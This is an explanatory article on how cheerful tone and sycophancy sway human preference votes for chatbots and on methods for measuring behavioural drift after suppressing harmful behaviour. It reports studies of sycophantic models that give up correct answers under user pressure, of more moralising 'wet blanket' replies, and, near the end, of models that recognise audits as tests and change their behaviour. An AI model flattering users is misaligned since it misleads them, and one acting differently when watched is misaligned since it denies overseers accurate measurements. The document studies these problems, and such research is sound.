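In April 2025, Arena, the organisation that runs Chatbot Arena, added sentiment and emoji to the style features it adjusts for. A Gemini model sorted the tone of each chatbot's side of the conversation into one of five categories. "Very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic or very cheerful, "neutral" meant calm and factual, and "negative" included mild criticism as well as frustration.

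Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. After the adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, while Claude 3.7, which had a more subdued style, rose. Positive sentiment still had a strong effect when the regression left out formatting, but that estimate would also include any advantage from the formatting that cheerful replies tend to have.

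Very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time and mildly negative ones 65% of the time, so people did not always prefer the more positive reply. Arena suggests that some users had asked for abuse, for example with "Roast me", and voted for the models that complied. A model whose insults were suppressed would lose votes on such prompts.

The analysis is observational, as Arena acknowledges, so the 64% is not necessarily due to tone. The win rates don't control for which model wrote each reply, and better models may also be more cheerful. The negative-tone category could also include correct replies that deliver bad news, such as telling a student their essay misses the question. If such a reply lost, the loss would reflect the news as well as the wording.

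### Prolific's HUMAINE analysis

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers a larger set of features, using votes up to June 2026. Prolific recruits paid participants and sells human evaluation, so it has a commercial interest in showing that human votes are informative. In its HUMAINE project, people from the UK and US talked to two anonymous models about a subject of their choice and then picked a winner. The results include 50,769 decisive votes on 51 models.

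Language models scored the conversations for features such as sycophancy and substance (how well the reply achieved the user's goal). Prolific then calculated how much each feature changed the odds of winning. The pooled figures are not adjusted for which model wrote each reply, while the within-model figures are adjusted for each model's overall strength. The last column converts the within-model figure into a win rate between two otherwise equal replies that differ by one standard deviation on that feature.

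| Feature | Pooled odds ratio | Within-model odds ratio | Equivalent win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance | 1.49 | 1.28 | 56% |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 | 53% |
| Length | 0.94 | 0.96 | 49% |

About 60% of the pooled effect of sycophancy disappears after adjusting for model strength, so some of the apparent reward for sycophancy came from differences between models, the confounding described above. This suggests that the more successful models tended to be more sycophantic. Prolific instead attributes the drop to weak models that happen to be sycophantic. But if weak models were more sycophantic, sycophancy would appear to lose votes, and the pooled effect would be lower than the within-model effect.

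The remaining effect of sycophancy is small but does not seem to be a by-product of better answers. Sycophancy had almost no correlation with substance (0.04), and adjusting for substance did not change its effect. Engagement, which Prolific distinguishes from agreeableness, had a larger within-model odds ratio (1.31). Neither score measures cheerfulness directly, but cheerfulness could plausibly affect either one.

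Prolific also recalculated its ranking of 51 models after removing the advantages from sycophancy, length and unfounded confidence, and the new ranking correlated with the original at 0.99. These advantages therefore barely changed the order of models that differ greatly in strength. They could matter more when a developer compares one model before and after suppression, because the two versions may be equally good at most tasks, and a small preference for one tone can then decide which wins. A ranking also shows only relative positions, so it would not change if every model became more flattering by the same amount.

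### How much do voters reward agreement?

Older collections of preferences also suggest that agreeableness has a modest average effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) graded pairs of replies from three collections for how far each reply endorsed the user's claims. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred reply was more agreeable in 28.4% of pairs, less agreeable in 19.8% and equally agreeable in the rest. That gap of 8.6 percentage points compares with 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of crowdworkers' choices, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which sampled people in five countries.

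The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate, which weakens the claim that people simply like flattery. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. How much voters reward sycophancy therefore depends on who they are, what the subject is and what instructions they receive.

Tone itself may have a weaker effect on crowdworkers. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that the chosen replies in HH-RLHF expressed slightly more joy and love and slightly less anger than the rejected ones, but sentiment and politeness each had little influence. The 64% from Arena is therefore best treated as a high estimate of the effect of tone alone.

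### Experiments on liking for sycophancy

Experiments can avoid some of these difficulties, because the researchers decide which replies are sycophantic. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In the first, participants read about a conflict in which others had judged the user to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took the user's side or did not. In the second, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

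The sycophantic replies also left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. In the first experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied whether the replies sounded human or machine-like, and the effects of sycophancy held in both styles. These effects therefore seem to come more from the replies approving of people's actions than from a friendly manner.

People also choose sycophantic models after trying the alternatives. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging model. When asked which they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely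 than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their standing instructions. One put accuracy before agreement, two were sycophantic to different degrees, and one had no special instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly pressed for a wrong answer, the accuracy-focused version ended up right 81.9% of the time, the version without special instructions 59.6%, and the most sycophantic version 8.7%.

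In a separate study, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the versions. On a five-point scale, the accuracy-focused version averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic version, and 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the uninstructed version. Adding sycophancy brought no significant gain over the uninstructed version, perhaps because it already agreed with users often. Naveed and Fain note that their instructions changed tone and agreement together, so either could explain the accuracy-focused version's lower ratings. They also measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so the participants were not knowingly choosing wrong answers.

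The experiment closest to an off-target change of tone used steering. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) trained a steering vector that made Llama 3.1 70B either warm and eager to form a relationship or cold and formal. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to versions with different steering strengths, and the participants talked to their version every weekday for four weeks.

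On scales from 0 to 100, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the cold ones. The difference in helpfulness was 0.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.9 to 2.3. Steering a model's manner can make people like it more without making it seem more helpful. But the intervention changed much more than cheerfulness, since the steered model also joked, simulated emotions and claimed to have had life experiences.

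The preference faded with use. Relationship-seeking versions were 11 points more engaging in the first conversation but only 4 points more by the twentieth. A typical preference comparison takes a few minutes, so it would measure the preference when it is strongest.

Kirk and colleagues found that moderately relationship-seeking versions of a model were the most appealing. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) reports a similar pattern for replies about personal and work conflicts. Ratings rose from critical replies to neutral or affirming ones, then fell for sycophantic ones. A suppression that makes a model slightly warmer may therefore gain more votes than one that makes it effusive.

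### A worked example

Suppose suppression changes only the tone of some replies. It turns 30% of them from neutral to very positive and leaves the other 70% exactly as they were. Suppose also that Arena's 64% is entirely an effect of tone. Voters will split evenly on the unchanged replies and prefer the suppressed model on 64% of the rest:

0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 64% = 54.2%

The suppressed model wins, with a lead of about 29 points on a leaderboard, although its answers are no more accurate, useful or safe.

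More votes would not reveal the mistake. The number needed to detect a difference from 50% is roughly

votes = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.5 / difference)²

where 1.96 is the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of reaching it. For a difference of 0.042, the formula gives about 1,100 votes. A larger study would make the developers more confident that people prefer the suppressed model, which is true, and perhaps also that it is better, which in this example is false.

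The tone could even hide a loss of quality. If suppression made the other 70% of replies slightly worse, so that they won only 44% of their votes, the total would be

0.7 × 44% + 0.3 × 64% = 50%

The developers would see a tie and might report that suppression had cost nothing.

The size of the bias depends heavily on how much tone itself affects votes. Suppose instead that the 30% of replies became one standard deviation more sycophantic, and that Prolific's within-model odds ratio of 1.12 is causal. Those replies would win about 52.8% of their votes, and the suppressed model would win about 50.8% overall. Detecting that difference would take roughly 27,000 votes. The two calculations are not directly comparable, because a change from neutral to very positive may be larger than one standard deviation, but they show that the bias could be anywhere from negligible to decisive.

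### Is tone part of quality?

One objection is that preferring a reply for its tone is not bias. People talk to chatbots for encouragement and company as well as information, and a kind reply to someone who has just lost their job is better than a curt one with the same facts. If suppression made the model kinder, voters were right to prefer it, and subtracting the effect of tone from the results would hide a real improvement.

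Zilinskas and colleagues' results give this objection some support. Adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models at least ten places in the ranking, but comparisons with other benchmarks did not show that the adjusted ranking measured capability better. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that a longer answer may also be more complete, so adjusting for length can remove evidence of quality. They recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side.

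The objection is right about what people prefer overall, but it doesn't support the inference about safety. Developers who count kindness as quality can accept the 54.2% as a real gain in quality. But they can't attribute that gain to the removal of harm, and they might have achieved it more easily by asking the original model to be kind. If they plan to suppress more concepts because people liked the first result, it matters whether people liked the removal of harm or the kinder tone.

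It also matters whether the tone suits the situation. Cheerfulness that pleases a voter asking for a recipe could hurt someone who is grieving, and an average over all prompts would hide this difference. A tone that people like may also not make a response more helpful. The models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be warmer made more factual errors, and participants in the steering trial did not find the warmer versions more helpful. A single vote doesn't show whether the tone made the response better or only more likable.

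Tone can still bias the results when people are asked to judge accuracy directly. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied how assertive replies were and found that assertiveness affected people's judgements of errors as well as their preferences. A cheerful tone might also affect how safe a reply seems, though that experiment did not test cheerfulness.

### Votes as a measure of safety

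Even experts' preferences can be a poor guide to safety. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, collected 26,804 preferences from more than 736 clinicians comparing models' answers to medical questions. In 5,168 of these comparisons, the same clinician also rated both answers for harmlessness and accuracy.

The preferred answer was less harmless than the other in only 4% of cases, but the two were equally harmless in about 42%, so the clinician must have chosen for some other reason in those cases. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the votes slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. Clarity and completeness are arguably part of a good medical answer, and Elhassan and colleagues did not measure cheerfulness. Their results therefore show that votes can diverge from safety, but not that tone is the reason.

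Members of the public may have even less evidence to judge by. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that voters in its general arena data did not noticeably favour less harmful replies or ones that raised ethical considerations. Papernotes' *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, a summary of the HUMAINE project's paper, reports that in an earlier round people declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety 65% of the time, but an overall tie only 10% of the time. If two models seem equally safe in an ordinary conversation, the overall vote has to depend on something else.

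Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, came closest to a human evaluation of harm suppression. They wrote requests that could be innocent or malicious, such as one for classic jokes, and told each of their 480 participants what motive to imagine. The participants then rated replies that refused flatly, refused with an explanation, offered something safer, gave only general information, or complied fully.

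Zheng and colleagues found that giving general information without usable details reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. Two models that both withhold the dangerous part of an answer could therefore receive very different ratings. Participants liked full compliance best, even when they were imagining a malicious motive, so a model could also gain approval by becoming less safe. But the replies differed in how much information they gave as well as in tone, and the study did not compare a model before and after suppression.

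Xu and colleagues asked crowdworkers to make such a comparison but did not measure whether a change in sentiment influenced their choices. None of the studies described here has shown that a change of tone biased a human evaluation of harm suppression. The evidence comes separately from steering that changed a model's manner, votes on models without suppression, and replies written to be sycophantic.

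The bias could also work against suppression. Suppose removing hostility made a model flatter in tone, so that 30% of its replies went from very positive to neutral. Reversing the calculation above, the suppressed model would win only 45.8% of the votes, and its developers might discard a safer model that was otherwise just as good.

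## How to measure drift after a safety intervention

A vote between two chatbots combines tone, usefulness and safety in a single choice, so developers have to score each attribute separately in the original and suppressed models to find out what a suppression has changed. Suppose a company has suppressed insults in its chatbot and wants to know what else changed. Most of the steps are the same whether it used a prompt, training or steering.

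### Stating the expected changes in advance

Before collecting any replies, the company should write down the target, the entailed changes and a panel of other attributes to score. The panel might include warmth, praise, severity of criticism, evasiveness, refusals, length, accuracy and variety. It should also include agreement, tested from both sides of each topic as Buchan did.

A written plan makes it harder to mistake a chance pattern for a side effect. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) tested whether small chatbots keep to a correct answer when the user objects. In a pilot with 50 questions, the model sometimes withdrew its answer without giving another. It did so in 5 of the 24 conversations in which the user said that everyone else disagreed, and in none of the 72 with other objections. The difference was statistically significant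 (p < 0.001) and had a plausible explanation, since that objection also asked the model to double-check. The pattern disappeared in the full experiment, where the model withdrew its answer in 9 of 636 conversations, only 2 of which involved that objection.

A fixed panel can also miss changes that nobody expected. The company could set aside some prompts for exploration and ask people to describe any differences between the two models' replies, without telling them which model produced each reply. It can then add the attributes they mention to the panel and test them on new prompts.

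### Choosing the prompts

Both models should answer the same prompts, because a difference in the prompts could otherwise look like a difference between the models. Subtracting the original model's score from the suppressed model's score on each prompt gives a paired difference. Goyal and Daumé's three kinds of specificity suggest using prompts that vary in how closely they relate to the suppressed concept.

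| Prompts | Example | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Invite the target | An angry user swears at the chatbot | Remaining insults and the entailed change |
| Resemble the target | A student asks what is wrong with an essay | Whether the chatbot still criticises |
| Unrelated to the target | Someone proudly shares a rice recipe | Off-target changes, with no entailed part |
| Unusual in form | The essay request appears inside a long role-play | Whether the other results still hold |

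The company should report these groups separately, because an average across them would mix entailed and off-target changes. Each prompt must also give the attributes a chance to appear. The proud cook might receive some flattery, but a question about the boiling point of water leaves little room for it. Ong and colleagues wrote prompts that gave each behaviour an occasion to appear without naming it. For example, a prompt for testing refusal made refusal reasonable but did not ask the model to refuse.

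### Comparing methods at the same effect on the target

Testing an intervention at only one strength can mislead, because the model may be close to breaking down at that strength, or the intervention may be too weak to do anything. Testing about five strengths, including zero, shows whether each side effect grows steadily or appears suddenly when the text starts to deteriorate.

Methods can be compared fairly when they suppress the concept by the same amount. Suppose steering removes 90% of the insults and raises warmth by 0.15 points, while a prompt removes 60% and raises warmth by 0.12. The prompt raises warmth less, but it also removes fewer insults. If steering at a lower strength removes 60% of the insults and raises warmth by only 0.10, steering is the more specific method.

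Saadatinia and colleagues varied the strength of each method and compared them only at settings that kept perplexity within a fixed limit. This limit excludes badly damaged text, but the methods can still differ in how much they change the target. On one toxicity test with Llama 3.1 8B, difference-of-means steering reduced toxicity by 0.090 and their method reduced it by 0.128. A comparison of tone at those settings would favour the weaker method. If two methods can't reach the same effect on the target, the company should plot each method's side effects against its effect on the target.

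### Controls

Chatbots usually choose words partly at random, so two sets of replies to the same prompts differ even if the model hasn't changed. The simplest control is to generate two independent sets of replies from the original model, using the same prompts, and compare them. Their differences show how much apparent drift comes from chance.

Steering also needs random directions as a control. The company would add several random directions of the same length at the same layer and measure the same panel. If these also make the chatbot warmer, the warmth may come from disturbing the activations in general and have little to do with insults. For a stricter control, the company would randomly split the texts used to build the insult direction into two groups and build a direction from the difference between them. Unlike a fully random direction, this reflects the variation found in those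 texts. For preference training, the corresponding control is a model trained on the same number of harmless pairs.

A comparison with an equally effective prompt is more practical because it shows whether steering or training is worth the trouble. In the prompt, the company should ask only for fewer insults, not for politeness, and it may need to try several wordings to match the effect on insults.

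### Checking the judge

Changing the scoring method can shift the results more than the suppression does. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) scored 2,250 tutoring conversations both by strict matching and with a judge model. The judge passed 949 conversations that strict matching failed and failed 67 that strict matching passed, so its success rate was 39 percentage points higher on the same text. Aamir and Bin Adil found a similar problem when they searched replies for the correct answer. The reply "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" contains the correct answer, Mars, even though the model has abandoned it. This search underestimated how often the models gave in by 18 points for one model and 24 for the other.

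Their first run with a judge model also failed, for a simpler reason. The program that read the verdicts searched for the word "correct", which also appears inside "incorrect", so it counted every wrong answer as right. The researchers noticed because the results showed a very small model answering every question correctly at first. Checking for impossible totals before any analysis takes little effort.

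A second judge model from another company can reveal some of the first one's quirks, but people should check both judges on each attribute separately, because a judge can be accurate on one attribute and inaccurate on another. In Ong and colleagues' study, the correlation between the judge and a human rater ranged from 0.30 to 1.00 across 15 behaviours. People should rate the replies without seeing the judge's ratings. More than one person should rate each reply, since low agreement between people means that the attribute is poorly defined.

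The sample that raters score should include replies from both models. If the judge scores every reply 0.1 points too warm, the error cancels when the company subtracts one model's score from the other's. But if the judge scores short replies as colder than they are, and suppression makes replies shorter, its scores will show a loss of warmth that no reader would notice.

### Reporting each attribute as well as a total

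An overall score can get worse even when some of the behaviours it covers improve. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 found that the model did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour, but was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints, hallucinate inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task. A developer who saw only the overall score would not know which behaviours had become worse.

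Totals based on squared changes, such as the entanglement score used by Siu and colleagues, also include noise. If none of 20 attributes has changed but each average has a standard error of 0.036, the total will still be about 0.036. The company can compare its total with the total for the original model measured against itself.

Even an average for one attribute can hide drift. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 1,707 comparisons between language models and versions compressed to use less memory. In 145 of them, the two versions had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those 145 they answered different questions correctly. Similarly, if suppression makes replies to cheerful users 0.2 points warmer and replies to angry users 0.2 points colder, the average change in tone could be zero. The company should publish the spread of the paired differences along with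 the average, and compare that spread with the spread of differences between the original model's two sets of replies.

Researchers disagree about whether to scale a change by the original score. Siu and colleagues scale the target effect by the room left for improvement, because high scores are harder to raise. They leave side effects unscaled. Scaling would treat a rise from 0.99 to 1 the same as a rise from 0 to 1, because both close the whole gap to a perfect score, even though the first hardly matters in practice.

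Unscaled changes can understate drift when the behaviour is rare and serious. If the share of replies that help with a crime rises from 1% to 2%, the change is only one percentage point, but the share has doubled. Unscaled changes are also hard to compare across attributes measured on different scales. Dividing each change by the standard deviation of the original model's scores puts them on a common scale, but it exaggerates tiny changes in attributes that rarely vary. Reports should therefore always include the original score and the unscaled change, since readers can calculate any other version from them.

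### How many prompts are enough?

The number of prompts depends on the smallest shift that matters and on how much the paired differences vary. The earlier formula for votes also works here, with the standard deviation of the paired differences in place of 0.5:

prompts = ((1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation / shift)²

If a small pilot gives a standard deviation of 0.4 on a sentiment scale from −1 to +1, the company needs (2.8 × 0.4 / 0.1)² ≈ 126 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.1. With 30 prompts, it would detect such a shift only about a quarter of the time.

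Pairing greatly reduces the number of prompts needed. If each model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.6, the same test on two separate sets of prompts would need about 565 prompts for each model. Extra replies to the same prompt help less than extra prompts because they reduce the randomness of sampling but not the variation between prompts. The company should therefore average the replies and count the prompt once. Each group that it wants to report separately also needs 126 prompts.

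Measuring drift in a yes-or-no attribute can take far more prompts. For these attributes, the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the share of prompts on which the two models differ. If suppression changes whether the chatbot refuses on 4% of prompts, the standard deviation is 0.2, and detecting a net shift of two percentage points takes about 780 prompts.

Testing more attributes makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent attributes and the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% if nothing has changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.25% for each attribute. This replaces 1.96 in the formula with 3.02 and raises the number of prompts needed to about 240.

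Ong and colleagues used the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported effects. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the kth with 0.05 × k / (number of tests). With 20 tests, the thresholds are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and so on. The method reports every effect up to and including the last one whose p-value is below its threshold. This suits a broad search for side effects, while Bonferroni suits a short list on which any false alarm would be a serious problem.

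### Showing that an attribute has not changed

If a test finds no significant shift in warmth, warmth may be stable or the test may have been too small. Developers who want to say that warmth has not changed need an equivalence test. They choose a margin, the smallest change that would matter, and assume that the true change is at least that large until the data show otherwise. They then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the change and check whether all of it lies within the margin.

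*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) applied this test to people's ratings of two systems for adjusting sound. The average difference was 0.115 on a five-point scale, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.229. The systems counted as equivalent because the interval fell within the study's preset margin of 0.25, but they would not have with a margin of 0.2.

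A difference can also be real but too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026) compared models' accuracy on English and Korean puzzles and found a statistically significant difference for four models. The differences were at most 4.8 points, well within the 10-point equivalence margin, so the two languages still counted as equivalent.

Whether two conditions count as equivalent depends heavily on the margin. In *MisconceptDialogue*, three of 15 pairs of conditions were equivalent with a margin of 5 points, and all 15 were equivalent with a margin of 10. Developers should choose the margin before seeing the results and explain their choice. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used 3 points on a 100-point scale because this was about a fifth of a standard deviation and smaller than the usual disagreement between human raters. For tone, a better margin might be the smallest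 shift that changes how people respond, which developers could estimate from their human studies.

Researchers rarely state a numerical margin for equivalence in advance, at least in model compression. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found no such margin for any of them.

Singh's formula for the number of test items is

items = ((1.645 + 0.84) × standard deviation / margin)²

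With a standard deviation of 0.4 and a margin of 0.1, the formula gives 99 prompts, which is too few for the intended 80% success rate. Both ends of the interval have to fall inside the margin, so the test will succeed only about 60% of the time even if the true change is zero. Replacing 0.84 with 1.28 corrects this and gives about 137 prompts. If the true change is 0.05, only half of the margin is left, and the company needs nearly 400 prompts.

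Showing that all 20 attributes are unchanged is harder still. With 137 prompts, each test has an 80% chance of success, but 20 independent tests have only about a 1% chance (0.8²⁰) of all succeeding. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 280 prompts, again assuming no true changes. Many developers will only be able to claim that a few important attributes are stable and that they found no significant shift in the rest.

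### Designing human comparisons

The company will probably also want to know whether people prefer the suppressed chatbot, and why. Tone-matched rewrites can separate the effects of tone and content. An editor or a language model writes four replies to each prompt, combining the content of the original or suppressed model with the tone of either one. Comparing different content in the same tone shows whether the content has improved, and comparing the same content in different tones shows how much people reward the tone. In the earlier example, where suppression changed only the tone and won 54.2% of the votes, matching the tone would bring the result back to 50%.

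All four versions should go through the rewriter, even those that keep their original tone, because rewriting can also make text clearer or shorter. Other people should then check that the facts and advice are the same. Some replies, such as "This is an excellent essay", can't be matched at all, because the praise is a judgement and a neutral version that leaves it out changes the content.

Asking separate questions takes less work than matching the replies for tone. Participants can say which reply is safer, more useful and friendlier, as well as which they prefer overall. Some prompts have to invite harm, or most pairs will be equally safe. A friendly tone may still influence the answers about safety and usefulness, as assertiveness influenced judgements of errors. Giving each question to a different group of people prevents one answer from influencing the next, but it does not remove the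 effect of tone. It is therefore better to ask the separate questions about tone-matched replies.

Statistical adjustment for tone needs no rewriting, so the company can apply it to votes it already has. However, it can wrongly attribute the effect of better answers to a more positive tone. Suppose the suppressed chatbot solves a problem that the original does not on 50 of 100 prompts, and its replies to those prompts are one point more positive as a result. Voters care only about whether the problem is solved, and they choose the suppressed chatbot 80% of the time on those prompts and 50% on the others, so it wins 65% of the votes overall.

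Adjusting for tone would lower its estimated win rate to 50%, erasing the whole improvement. Adding a measure of whether each reply solved the problem would fix this example, but in practice no set of measures captures everything that makes a reply useful. A noisy measure of tone can cause the opposite error, because the regression removes only part of tone's effect. An adjusted result is therefore best treated as a check on the raw one, and rewrites provide stronger evidence about the cause.

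### Checking that the steering direction is real

If a company tries to suppress insults with a steering direction built from only a few texts, the direction may not represent insults at all. The company would then wrongly attribute the resulting drift to the removal of insults.

Aamir and Bin Adil published a protocol for detecting this drift in September 2026. They looked for a direction for giving in to objections in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and a Llama model with 1 billion. To find it, they took the difference of means between conversations in which the model gave in and those in which it kept its answer. They measured how well the direction separated the two groups with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen conversation in which the model gave in scores higher than one in which it kept its answer. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

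In a pilot with 52 conversations, the direction had an AUROC of 0.81 on the data used to build it, but only 0.53 when the researchers built it from some questions and tested it on others. Each activation consisted of 1,536 numbers, and with so many dimensions and so few examples, a difference of means can separate almost any two groups in the data used to build it. The researchers held out whole questions because conversations about the same question share most of their text.

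The researchers shuffled the labels 20 times and repeated the whole procedure to see what scores meaningless labels produce. They also checked that the procedure could detect a known difference, whether the prompt contains an objection. They decided in advance that a usable direction must reach 0.70 and score clearly higher than the shuffled labels. With larger samples, the best scores were 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama, while the known difference scored 1.00 in both. Since neither direction passed, the researchers did not test whether either could change the models' behaviour.

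The control was easy because an objection makes a prompt visibly longer. It shows that the procedure works, but not that it could detect a subtle direction. The negative result covers only two very small models and one position in the text. A direction that passes the test may still fail to steer the model, since a model can represent a concept without using that direction to produce its output. The protocol is a check to run before measuring drift, not a replacement for measuring it, because a direction that passes may still have large side effects.

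### Forecasting side effects

Measuring every side effect of every steering direction takes a lot of compute, so Ong and colleagues tested whether they could use 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered replies per model to predict the effects in their matrix.

Their forecast has two parts, both learned from the unsteered replies. One is a map, W, which predicts the activations at a later layer from those at the layer where steering would take place. The other is a probe for each behaviour, a list of numbers r that estimates the behaviour's score from the later activations. For a steering direction v,

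forecast = (W × v) · r

A positive result means that adding the direction should increase the behaviour, and subtracting it should reduce the behaviour.

Suppose the insult direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the probe for criticism is (0.5, −0.5). Their inner product is −0.1, which suggests that removing insults would increase criticism. But if the layers between the intervention and the probe add half of the second number to the first, the direction becomes (1.0, 0.8) and the inner product becomes +0.1, so removing insults should reduce criticism. The method also treats the steered and measured behaviours differently, so it can predict effects of opposite sign for the same pair of behaviours, depending on which one the engineer steers.

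Ong and colleagues looked at the tenth of side effects that the method predicted to be largest. The method gave the right sign for 68% to 78% of them, depending on the model, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. The similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of the variation in the effects overall, but it predicted the sign nearly as well as the method did. Similarity was right for 66% to 75% of the effects it predicted to be largest, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. However, the method needs only a probe, so it can be used for behaviours that have no working steering direction, where similarity can't.

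In all three models, the similarity between a steering direction and the refusal direction did not correlate positively with the steering direction's effect on refusals. This result does not support a common safety check, in which engineers sometimes assume that a direction is safe if it has little similarity to the refusal direction. The correlation was not shown to be zero, because an equivalence test with about 50 directions could not establish that it was within 0.2 of zero.

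The forecast was less useful for predicting the size of an effect. Size depended mainly on the behaviour being measured, since some behaviours shift under almost any steering. A developer who knows from earlier experiments which behaviours do this can predict the largest effects better than the forecast does. The top tenth of predictions contained only 18% to 23% of the largest effects, and finding 62% to 69% of them meant checking half the candidates. A forecast can help a company decide what to add to its panel, but it can't justify leaving an attribute out. Ong and colleagues have not tested it on fine-tuning or preference training, which do not add a single known direction.

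### What developers report

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 includes several of the steps above. Anthropic used another model to probe the behaviour of each model it compared, running about 2,900 sessions per model across about 1,450 scenarios. A judge model then scored every transcript on several dozen attributes, including those that seemed irrelevant to the scenario. Anthropic notes that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on the choice of scenarios.

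Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it gave discouraging, dismissive or moralising replies slightly more often. Anthropic calls these "wet blanket" responses. The audit found no improvement in warmth, and internal users described the model as cooler and more reserved in personal conversations. The change in tone resembles the harshness that appeared when Anthropic's researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from positive emotions.

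But the two Sonnet models differ in much more than sycophancy, so the comparison can't show that reducing sycophancy made the model cooler. Anthropic could investigate this by comparing versions from just before and just after the relevant training. It already keeps snapshots from different stages and a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Comparing the helpful-only version with the released one would show the combined drift from all the safeguards, but not the effect of any single one.

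Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) also reports attributes separately. Compared with Claude Opus 5, the model was slightly more even-handed on political prompts and gave slightly fewer harmless responses to single harmful requests, mainly on illegal substances. Its election integrity results were slightly lower but "within the margin of error", so the test did not establish a difference. To claim that these results were unchanged, Anthropic would need an equivalence test with a stated margin.

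Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic found signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, and 36% for Opus 5.5, that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites these figures and argues that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

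Suppressing a concept could distort measurements of drift if it makes the model better at recognising tests. The model might then be more careful or polite during the audit than in ordinary use, and the differences between its answers and the original model's would include that change, even though both answer the same prompts. Developers could check for this by repeating the comparison on prompts from real conversations, with users' consent and private details removed, and seeing whether the shifts in tone are the same size.
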